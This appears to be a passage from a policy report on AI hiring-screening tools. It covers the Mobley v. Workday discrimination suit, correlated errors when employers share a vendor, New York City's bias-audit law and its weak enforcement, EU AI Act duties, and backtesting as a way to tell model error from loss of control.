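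Employers can forecast much of a screening tool's behaviour by running it repeatedly and testing it on pairs of edited resumes. They can't say whether a particular applicant near the cut-off will pass, but they can estimate the odds, so this unpredictability is the mild form. The estimates hold only for the model, instructions and type of job tested, and the tests miss effects that nobody thought to look for. Rhea and colleagues learned how Humantic AI treated LinkedIn links only because they happened to notice identical personality profiles.

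Some of the tools clearly broke their specification. Crystal gave different scores to the same text in different formats, and language models shortlisted applicants who lacked required qualifications. Amazon's models learned to favour men from training data that was biased towards men, so that fault lay in Amazon's choice of data. Variation between runs is harder to classify, because employers seldom specify how much they will accept.

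An employer that finds a fault while a vacancy is open can rescore every application, and it can also check for faults itself. Rhea and colleagues audited two vendors from the outside with about $3,000 of subscriptions, and any employer can have recruiters read a random sample of rejected applications. Under the working definition, the faults in these studies are therefore mostly model errors. An employer that rejects applicants automatically and never reviews a sample of them has neglected to check its tool, much like a trading firm that never tests whether its program has learned to collude. It would have lost control only if no available test could have revealed the fault before it filled the posts. Amazon was not close to losing control, since it found the bias within about a year and eventually ended the project.

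## Mobley v. Workday and screening by a shared vendor

An employer can test its own screening tool, but it can't see how the same applicant fares at other employers that use the same tool. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from one vendor, Workday, and got none. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination. By July 2026 the rulings in the case had decided only which claims could go ahead, who could join the suit and what evidence each side had to hand over, and no court had found that Workday's tools discriminate.

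### The claims and Workday's denial

Workday sells personnel software by subscription. Applicants who click on a job advertisement often reach a Workday page on the employer's website, where they upload a resume. The company processed almost a million applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

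In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out Mobley's claims. He accused Workday of discriminating by race, age and disability, both intentionally and through *disparate impact*, where a practice puts a group at a disadvantage whether or not anyone intended it. In one of his examples, he applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In another, he applied to Hewlett Packard for a job whose requirements, he says, mirrored those of the contract job he already had there, and he received a rejection the next month.

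Workday denies the allegations. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a company spokesperson said that Workday's AI tools make no hiring decisions and that customers keep full control of hiring. The spokesperson also said the tools assess only job qualifications, not traits such as race or age.

Whether a tool makes decisions depends on what recruiters do with its output. A recruiter who opens only the applications marked "strong" has in effect let the tool reject the rest. Workday's website advertised that its software could save time by "automatically dispositioning" candidates or moving them forward. The claim that the tools ignore protected traits is a good answer to a charge of intentional discrimination, but not to one of disparate impact. Amazon's abandoned models did not need an applicant's sex as an input to mark down women's resumes, and a tool could similarly infer age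 from a graduation year.

### The rulings from 2024 to 2026

Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. According to *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (Law and the Workplace, 2024), she found that one man's experience was not enough to show a broad disparity.

The amended complaint survived in part. In July 2024 Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and, because Workday does not find workers for employers, rejected the argument that it was an employment agency. But US discrimination law also covers employers' agents, so Workday could be liable if employers had given it their traditional task of rejecting applicants or advancing them to interview. At this stage a judge has to treat the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so Lin decided only that this theory was plausible.

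She supported it with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly supplies a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know. Because the employers did not intend to discriminate, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination if the law did not reach the vendor.

On 16 May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join his age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. It excludes anyone who failed only on criteria the employer had chosen. Lin wrote that Workday would be no different from a spreadsheet in that situation. Workday told the court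 that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, but that figure is not limited to applications from people the order covers.

Some reports have confused preliminary certification of a collective action with certification of a class. In a class action for damages, a judge must normally find that the questions the members share outweigh their individual ones, and the result then binds every member who has not opted out. In a collective action, only people who sign up take part. Preliminary certification requires little evidence and only allows possible members to be notified, and the judge can reverse it once both sides have exchanged evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) uses the wrong term in its headline but describes the ruling correctly in the text. ITPro's article wrongly reports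 that a judge approved a class action. In June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss AI Discrimination Suit in California* (2026) still correctly referred to a "proposed" class complaint.

In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have decided the opposite, so a higher court could still end the age claim on a point of law before anyone examines how the tools treat older applicants.

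On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled on another motion to dismiss. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Under that law, Workday would be liable for its own conduct even if the employer were not liable. She also allowed a claim that the tools use signs such as medical leave to screen out people with health problems. The plaintiffs had added two other arguments without permission, so she dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans and struck out the theory that Workday was liable because it had used the same procedures to hire its own staff. A Duane Morris lawyer stresses in the firm's *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026) that this was not a final ruling on the merits. On 6 July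 the judge refused to let Workday appeal the March ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

### What a hundred rejections can show

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Lin found Mobley's amended complaint plausible partly because of the large number of rejections and their timing. These are reasons to investigate, but they are weak proof.

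Suppose that 5 per cent of applications for a certain kind of job lead to an interview, and that each application is an independent draw. The chance of 100 failures in a row is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%.

That looks suspicious for one person, but if a million people each sent 100 applications, about 5,900 would have such a run by bad luck alone, and people with the worst runs are the most likely to sue. If only 2 per cent of applications led to an interview, the chance of such a run would be 13 per cent. One person's applications also aren't independent, because the same resume goes out each time and a hundred recruiters might dislike the same thing about it.

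The timing of the rejections is better evidence, but only of automation, since few recruiters reject people at half past one in the morning. A simple eligibility question, such as one about a licence, can cause an instant rejection as easily as an AI score can. Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, says she received some rejections stating that she lacked minimum requirements she actually met. A biased score could cause that, but so could a misread resume or a badly worded question.

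To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need each application's record: the employer's settings, the answers to eligibility questions, the AI score, what triggered the rejection, and some indication of age. The invented figures below show why. Older applicants do equally badly overall in the last two columns, but for different reasons.

| | Under 40 | 40 and over, if the score is at fault | 40 and over, if a question is at fault |
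|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Passed the employer's questions | 800 | 800 | 400 |
| Passed the AI score | 480 | 240 | 240 |
| Pass rate at the AI score | 60% | 30% | 60% |

An eligibility question that halves the number of older applicants may also be unlawful, but the employer wrote it. A gap in scores between older and younger applicants would not by itself prove that the scoring is biased by age, since older people may apply for different jobs. The most direct test would be to score the same resumes twice, changing only the graduation years.

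Workday says it tests its products for bias. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the plaintiffs' request for the test results. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the results. Workday had mentioned the tests in a public fact sheet, but Beeler held that this did not waive the privilege. The ruling gives vendors a reason to run their bias tests through lawyers, which keeps the results from plaintiffs, the people best placed to challenge them.

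### Who can see a fault and who can correct it

The court documents show how Workday and its customers divide knowledge and control between them.

| | Can see | Cannot normally see | Can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The rejection and when it came | The score, the settings, other applicants | The resume, for the next application |
| Employer | Scores and settings for its own vacancies | The model's workings, results at other employers | Its own settings and decisions |
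| Vendor | The model, its own tests, which customers use AI features | Customers' applicant data | The model, for all customers |

Workday stores applicants' data on its own servers, but its contracts forbid it to look at their confidential details unless a court orders it to. It can look up the score that Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant if the customer agrees. If a fault lowers someone's score at a hundred employers, each employer sees only one unremarkable low score. Only Workday's servers hold all hundred scores, and Workday has agreed not to read them without a court order or the customers' consent.

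This division caused problems for the plaintiffs when they tried to obtain the data. Beeler refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday had a legal right to obtain it on demand. Yet some of the outside parties the plaintiffs had subpoenaed said the plaintiffs should get it from Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate.

She did order Workday to hand over reports on the make-up of its own workforce. Workday itself uses the AI tools it sells to customers, so these reports are relevant to what it knew about possible disparities.

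The ability to correct an error is also split between the employer and Workday. An employer can reopen an application while the post is vacant, or switch off the AI feature, but only Workday can repair the model, and Workday can't give anyone an interview. Applicants have the strongest reason to want the model repaired and their applications reopened, but they can't do either themselves.

### The Eightfold case and the right to see a score

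In a lawsuit filed in California in 2026, the plaintiffs seek to give applicants more of this information. According to HR Dive, they accuse the vendor Eightfold AI of compiling reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent. They allege that Eightfold collected personal information from unverified outside sources and ranked candidates by their "likelihood of success".

The plaintiffs argue that such reports fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 US law that lets people see and dispute the files credit agencies keep on them. When a report is used in hiring, the law generally requires employers to give applicants a copy before rejecting them because of it. If the plaintiffs are right, applicants could discover a mistake while the employer can still correct it.

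This would help most with errors of fact, such as a missing job or a degree that belongs to someone with the same name. It would help less when an applicant's facts are right but the score is unfairly low, because one score means little without others to compare it with. It would not reveal a disparate impact, which the Workday plaintiffs need group data to show. The Eightfold plaintiffs want each person's own file, so neither case would make the other unnecessary.

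### Ten employers and one score

A shared tool changes outcomes even if it is unbiased and no less accurate than the tools it replaces. Suppose ten employers each reject 70 per cent of applicants. If their decisions are independent, the share of applicants whom all ten reject is

0.7^10 ≈ 2.8%.

If all ten employers use the same score and the same cut-off, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all of them is 70 per cent. The other 30 per cent of applicants pass everywhere. The average applicant still passes at three employers out of ten, and each employer still rejects 70 per cent of applicants, so an employer that looks only at its own figures will notice no difference.

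Most real cases lie between these extremes. If five of the ten employers share a score and the other five decide independently, all ten reject 0.7 × 0.7^5, or about 12 per cent, of applicants. If each employer has its own score, and the scores follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5 between any two, all ten reject about 25 per cent.

Some agreement between employers is desirable, because they should all reject an applicant who lacks a required licence. The harm comes from shared mistakes. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects one suitable applicant in five. If ten employers shared that tool, all ten would reject one suitable applicant in five, compared with about one in ten million if they used ten independent tools of the same quality.

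In the example, employers never return to the people they rejected. In practice, ten employers can't all hire the same few applicants, and the employers who miss out may lower their cut-off. This reduces the number of people rejected by every employer, but only if employers go back to the original list of applicants instead of advertising the job again.

### How a more accurate tool can lower the quality of hiring

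In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that employers can also lose from sharing a tool. In their model, two employers each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each uses either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter, so both employers adopt it, but the people they hire can be worse overall than those the two recruiters would have chosen.

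An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Two suitable applicants and one unsuitable one apply. A recruiter ranks the unsuitable applicant first 10 per cent of the time, second 30 per cent and last 60 per cent. The algorithm's figures are 5, 28 and 67 per cent, so it is better at every position. Both the recruiter and the algorithm are equally likely to rank either suitable applicant above the other.

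If both employers use the algorithm, they hire the first and second names on the same list. One of them therefore hires the unsuitable applicant whenever that person comes first or second, which happens 5 + 28 = 33 per cent of the time.

If both use their own recruiters, the employer that chooses first makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time. In the other 90 per cent, the second employer makes a mistake if its recruiter ranked the unsuitable applicant first (10 per cent), or ranked them second behind the person who has just been hired away (half of 30 per cent). The total is

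0.10 + 0.90 × (0.10 + 0.15) = 32.5%.

| Who screens | A hires the unsuitable applicant | B hires the unsuitable applicant | Either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 16.25% | 16.25% | 32.50% |
| A uses the algorithm, B a recruiter | 11.05% | 16.88% | 27.93% |
| Both use the algorithm | 16.50% | 16.50% | 33.00% |

Employer A gains a good deal by switching to the algorithm. Employer B then gains a little by switching too, but both end up slightly worse off than before either switched. When they share a ranking, the second employer to hire takes the runner-up, whereas its own recruiter would give a second opinion on the remaining candidates.

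The result holds only if the employers compete for the same people and the errors in the rankings behave in certain ways, though several standard statistical models meet these requirements. The algorithm also has to be only somewhat better than the recruiters. If it ranked the unsuitable applicant first 2 per cent of the time and second 10 per cent, sharing it would cut the mistakes to 12 per cent. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that the loss can occur, but they did not show how often it does. Employers who use a shared tool only to draw up a long list, and then interview separately, regain much of the benefit of a second opinion.

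### Correlated errors in language models

Employers could try to avoid these problems by choosing different vendors. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg (2025) tested how much that would help in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

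Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar mistakes. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Ross and colleagues found something similar in a handful of models that traded shares. Kim and colleagues also had models rate resumes against job descriptions and used the ratings to simulate a job market. The effects of correlated errors in that market were consistent with the theory of shared algorithms, in which the same applicants tend to be rejected everywhere.

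An employer that uses a different vendor may therefore not get an independent opinion, especially if both vendors build on similar language models. The 60 per cent figure doesn't transfer directly to hiring, because exam questions often include a tempting wrong answer that people choose too, and a resume has no answer key. The simulated market is closer to hiring, but it can't show how many real applicants are rejected everywhere because of a shared mistake.

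### Shared human biases and different settings

Defenders of screening tools can fairly reply that human recruiters are not independent either. They read the same advice, prefer the same universities and may share the same prejudices, so the 2.8 per cent in the example is unrealistic. But there is evidence that human bias varies a good deal between employers. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Applications with distinctively Black names received fewer replies, and the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. An applicant who faces bias at one of these companies has a better chance at many of the others, but would not if all 108 used the same biased tool in the same way.

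Workday also replies that its customers do not all use the tool in the same way. They can switch AI features on or off and ignore the results, and a spokesman told The Spokesman-Review that not all clients choose the AI tools. Lin did not see this as a reason to refuse preliminary certification, because the effect of the AI system is a common question even if some employers rely on it more than others. Workday can raise the point again when it asks her to reconsider.

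Different settings make it less likely that an applicant fails everywhere. With one shared score and ten different cut-offs, an applicant fails at all ten only by scoring below the lowest. If the most lenient employer rejects 40 per cent, the share shut out falls from 70 to 40 per cent. Candidate Skills Match also compares each application with a particular job posting, so the same person can be "low" for one post and "strong" for another. But different settings don't correct a mistake made before the comparison. If the software misreads a resume, the applicant is at a disadvantage with every employer that relies on it. The size of the effect among Workday's customers depends on how many use the scores and how closely they follow them, and nobody has published those figures.

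### The three questions

An employer can forecast how many applicants a tool will reject for its own vacancies, but not how many of those applicants other employers will also reject. Trading firms were in a similar position in May 2010, when their rivals kept their settings private. The vendor could forecast this overlap from data it already stores, if its customers agreed.

Nobody outside Workday can yet tell whether its tools followed their specification. If the tools are supposed to compare skills but mark people down for their age, they violated that specification. If they compare skills correctly but employers' postings favour skills that younger people tend to list, the fault lies in what the employers asked for. Repeated rejection can also occur with no fault in any single tool. If ten employers each use a score as intended and together shut out the same people, that is an interaction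 failure.

Each employer keeps control of its own hiring, since it can switch off the scores and reopen applications. But no employer can detect a pattern that spans many employers, and applicants who suspect such a pattern have to go to court, which is far too slow to save their chance at a particular job. Mobley sued in 2023, and more than three years later the plaintiffs were still arguing over who had to give them the data.

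This is not clearly a loss of control under the working definition, even if the allegations are true. Workday's contracts are the main obstacle to its looking for such a pattern, and it could ask its customers to change them. Workday also says it tests its tools for bias, and if those tests can detect a disparity, leaving it in place would be a choice. The case for loss of control would be much stronger if no available test could have revealed the disparity in time.

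## New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools

The applicants suing Workday have spent years trying to obtain figures on how its tools treat different groups. New York City requires some employers to publish such figures. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law bars employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has compared the tools' results by sex and race within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

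### What the law requires and whom it covers

An employer must commission an audit every year and post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also notify applicants who live in the city. The employer has to explain how to request another selection process only if one is available, and the law does not require it to offer one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates the law when it says that the notice informs applicants of a right to opt out.

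Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and co-authors put the maximum at $547,500 a year, which assumes one $1,500 violation every day. But the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting.

The law covers hiring and promotion but not pay or dismissal. According to Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*, it applies if the job is based at an office in the city at least part of the time, if the job is remote but tied to an office in the city, or if an employment agency in the city uses the tool. It protects only people who have applied for a specific job, so software that searches a database for people to invite to apply is exempt.

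The New York City Administrative Code (2021) limits the law to software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows this phrase to three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
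- The employer gives the output more weight than any other single criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion it reached from other factors, such as a recruiter's judgment.

The computer must also have chosen at least some of the inputs and their weights, so a keyword filter that someone set up by hand is exempt no matter how many applicants it rejects.

Suppose two employers use the same scoring tool. One weights the score at 40 per cent and a work sample and a recruiter's rating at 30 per cent each, so it needs an audit. The other weights the score at 30 per cent and the other two at 35 per cent each, so it doesn't need one, even though any fault in the tool is the same. Few employers define their weights this exactly. Each judges for itself how much it relies on the tool, and Wright and co-authors point out that the law has no formal procedure for challenging that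 judgment.

A cut-off makes this judgment harder. If recruiters open only the 50 highest-scoring applications out of 1,000, the employer has rejected the other 950 on the score alone. On the most natural reading of the rule, this employer needs an audit. But its managers may think of the score as one factor among several, because that is how they use it for the 50 applications they read.

### The impact ratio

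Auditors have to report an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the group selected most often.

If a tool passes 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 40 and 30 per cent, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below this benchmark. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal discrimination law, calls the benchmark "merely a rule of thumb", according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, keep using the tool and still comply, though applicants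 could sue under other laws. One worked example in the department's rule includes a ratio of 0.33 without comment.

For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. That share can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 50, and 40 of them are men, the selection rates are 8 per cent for men and 2 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.25.

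When a group is small, one person's score can change the ratios sharply. In the rule's example of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", Hispanic men (12 of 16) and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men (3 of 4) share the highest rate, 75 per cent. If the fourth man in the smaller group had also scored above the median, the highest rate would have been 100 per cent, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1.00 to about 0.75. An auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, but these four men make up 2.4 per cent.

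### What a lottery would score

Suppose an employer replaces its screening tool with a lottery that gives every applicant a 30 per cent chance of passing. Every group has the same expected selection rate, so each group's impact ratio is 1, apart from random variation. Yet the lottery has no validity, because the applicants it passes are no more suitable on average than those it rejects. If 300 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, it passes about 90 of them and rejects the other 210.

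With 20 men and 20 women, the lottery would produce a ratio below 0.8 about six times in ten, compared with about once in a thousand with 1,000 of each. The law does not require a test of statistical significance, but the audit summary must give the number of applicants in each group, so a careful reader can allow for the effect of group size.

Randomness can also hide a real disparity. Suppose the tool that passes 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women develops a fault and decides half of all cases at random, with a 35 per cent chance of passing. The rates become 37.5 and 32.5 per cent, and the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.87. The tool now meets the four-fifths benchmark even though it has become less accurate. A stability audit, which submits the same resume more than once, would catch this fault.

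A low ratio is equally ambiguous. If a job requires a licence that 40 per cent of male applicants and 30 per cent of female applicants hold, a tool that checks licences perfectly will have a ratio of 0.75. Whether the employer should require the licence is a separate question, and the requirement may well deserve a challenge.

The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity. It omits age and disability, so a compliant audit would contain no evidence on Derek Mobley's claim that Workday's tools screen out older applicants.

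### What auditors can and cannot obtain

The auditor must be independent of both the employer and the vendor, but nobody licenses or approves auditors. To calculate the ratios, an auditor needs a record of who applied, each person's sex and race, and who passed, but not the tool itself. Most employers lease their tools, and according to Wright and co-authors, neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's model or training data. An auditor who has only a table of results can't rerun an application to see whether its score changes.

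Auditors must perform the required calculations but may do more. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI audits, explains that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. An auditor may also exclude particular periods if the summary discloses this. An employer can therefore comply by commissioning either a thorough audit or a cheap one.

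The demographic data are often incomplete, because applicants don't have to state their sex or race. The summary has to give the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, but the ratios leave them out. Suppose a tool passes 400 of 1,000 men, 340 of 1,000 women and 100 of 400 people who did not state their sex. The published ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's would be 0.85. If everyone who did not state their sex were a woman, it would be 0.79. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often put the audited tools below the four-fifths benchmark.

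An employer with too little data of its own may use invented or specially collected test data, or pooled data from several employers that use the same tool. Employers with plenty of data may also use pooled data if they contribute some of their own. Pooling can hide a serious problem at one employer, as these hypothetical figures show.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
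|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Nine other employers together | 3,600 of 9,000 (40%) | 3,600 of 9,000 (40%) | 1.00 |
| All ten, pooled | 4,000 of 10,000 (40%) | 3,800 of 10,000 (38%) | 0.95 |

All ten employers may publish the 0.95 ratio, including the one whose own ratio is 0.50. That employer's lower ratio could come from its job descriptions or from a setting it chose, in which case the vendor's other customers would not have the same problem.

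Pooling can also create a disparity that exists at no employer. If one employer passes 60 per cent of applicants and another 20 per cent, but each passes men and women at the same rate, the pooled ratio will still be low for women if most of them applied to the stricter employer. Gerchick and colleagues complain that the published audits often do not make clear how auditors combined the data. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for an audit firm, list data requirements and data reliability among the law's unsolved problems.

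### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and co-authors had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13, or 3 per cent.

These figures don't measure how many employers break the law, though they are often read that way. If the students found no audit or notice for an employer, that employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that it relies on the tool too little for the law to apply. It might have posted the audit where the students did not look, or sent its notices by e-mail, which the rule allows. It might also have ignored the law, or commissioned an audit and withheld the result. Outsiders can't distinguish between these cases. Wright and co-authors call this "null compliance" and stress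 that their study measures a rate of compliance but not a rate of non-compliance.

The published audits probably give too favourable a picture. In the reports that Wright and co-authors collected, 96 per cent of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. But employers with bad results have a strong reason not to publish them, since a discrimination suit can cost far more than the city's fines, so the high ratios may reflect which employers published as much as how well the tools work.

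Gerchick and colleagues later searched for more than a year and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, up to early November 2024. These included audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. They contrast this with an industry estimate that over 98 per cent of those companies use applicant tracking software. The contrast is suggestive at best, because much of that software only stores and sorts applications and would not need an audit. They also found that some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to check whether a tool's results have changed.

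### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. Vilda Vera Mayuga, its commissioner at the time, told the City Council in June 2025 that there had been few complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She said the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task.

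In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the department's enforcement up to June 2025 ineffective. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply, especially because applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them.

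The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, in areas such as the auditor's independence and data quality. Neither figure is a good guide to employers in general, because the review covered only companies that researchers had already identified as having published audits.

The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints, closer reviews of audits and more use of the city's technical staff. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all of the potential problems.

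Wright and co-authors had written that the law gave the department no power to start its own investigations. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the department did have this power but rarely used it. The staff are probably right, since the department reviewed the 32 companies itself and said it relied on complaints because it was short of resources.

The department has since gained staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. In September 2026 he announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). That autumn the department warned firms about algorithms that harm workers. It proposed a rule that a firm cannot escape liability by blaming its technology, but the proposal concerns consumer law and may not apply to hiring. Its largest worker settlement, $131.5 million from the delivery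 company DoorDash, concerned pay. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. The audit requirement has not changed, so more active enforcement would produce more audits of the same limited kind.

### What the EU's AI Act would add

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats recruitment software as high-risk and imposes duties on vendors as well as employers. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems (National Law Review, July 2026).

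An employer's view of how much it relies on a tool matters less under the EU AI Act than under New York's law. A vendor can claim an exemption for a system that only does preparatory work, unless the system profiles people. Scoring applicants on their work history will usually count as profiling.

High-risk systems must automatically record events while they run, and vendors and employers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Logs can show when a tool's scores began to shift, which would help an employer trace a fault to a software update. They reveal instability only if someone resubmits old applications and compares the results. This test would need the original resumes, which the Act does not expressly require hiring systems to log. An employer that reviews its tool once a year may also find that the older logs are gone.

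Under the Act's rules on human oversight, trained staff must be able to understand a system's limits, overrule its output and stop it. This gives the employer a remedy, but a recruiter who sees only one score per applicant still can't see that the system is unstable. Vendors must also design systems to keep overseers aware of the temptation to trust the output too much. This is sensible, but Wilson and colleagues' experiment shows how strong that temptation can be.

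The accuracy and robustness requirement is the duty most likely to expose instability. A vendor must achieve an appropriate level of both, keep performance consistent over the system's life, and state its accuracy measures in the instructions. To demonstrate consistency, a vendor would almost certainly have to run the same application repeatedly and in different formats. But the Act sets no numerical threshold, and a tool that agrees with biased recruiters could count as accurate.

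Loss of control develops over time, so continuous monitoring would be the best way to detect it. Employers must monitor how a system operates, and suspend it and tell the vendor if they suspect a serious risk. Vendors must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. But the Act does not clearly require employers to share applicants' data with vendors, so contracts like Workday's could still prevent a vendor from finding patterns across employers.

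### The three questions

An employer can use a New York City audit to forecast roughly what share of each sex and racial group its tool will pass, if the audit used the employer's own data and neither the tool nor the mix of applicants has changed. If the audit used data pooled from several employers, the employer may not be able to forecast even that. The audit does not show how much an applicant's score would vary between runs.

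The ratio also cannot show whether the tool followed its specification. The lottery has a better ratio than the licence check, even though the licence check works exactly as intended and the lottery would fail any specification to find qualified people.

A yearly audit is too slow to protect the applicants for a particular job. The rule does not require a new audit when the vendor changes the model, so if an update introduces a fault the day after an audit, the employer may not learn of it for a year. If each vacancy stays open for six weeks, the employer could fill eight posts in a row in that time.

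The employer can still keep control of the tool despite the slow audit. It can resubmit a few dozen applications to the tool after each update and have recruiters read a random sample of rejections while the job is still open. A favourable audit makes the employer less likely to do either.

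## Tests that separate loss of control from model error

A New York City bias audit measures only group results, so it can't distinguish a hiring tool that picks applicants by lottery from one that correctly checks their licences. Deciding whether an operator has lost control or merely has a faulty model takes several measurements, and six tests can help. One directly applies the working definition of loss of control by comparing how fast harm grows with how fast people can stop it. The others help establish whether anything abnormal happened, where the fault lies and what would correct it.

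### Comparing outcomes with limits written beforehand

A firm can judge whether a result was abnormal only if it decided beforehand what counts as normal. Banks make this judgment with a *backtest*. Every day, a bank's risk model estimates a loss that trading should exceed on only 1 day in 100. The bank later counts the days on which it lost more than the estimate, which supervisors call exceptions. The test requires only a record of the bank's daily forecasts and results.

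Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, a correct model produces 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions on average. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is

C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*),

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. A correct model has no exceptions in about 8 per cent of years, and ten or more in only about 0.03 per cent.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* sets international standards for this test and sorts the results into three zones: green for up to four exceptions, amber for five to nine, and red for ten or more. The multiplier used to set the bank's capital requirement rises with the count, from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red. The amber zone exists because the Committee's probabilities show that no single cut-off works well.

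| Days on which losses really exceed the estimate | Chance of five or more exceptions | Chance of ten or more exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the model is right) | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 56.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 87.2% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 99.5% | 80.5% |

A cut-off of five exceptions would reject a correct model in about one year in nine. With a cut-off of ten, a model that produces three times as many exceptions as it should would still pass in nearly four years out of five.

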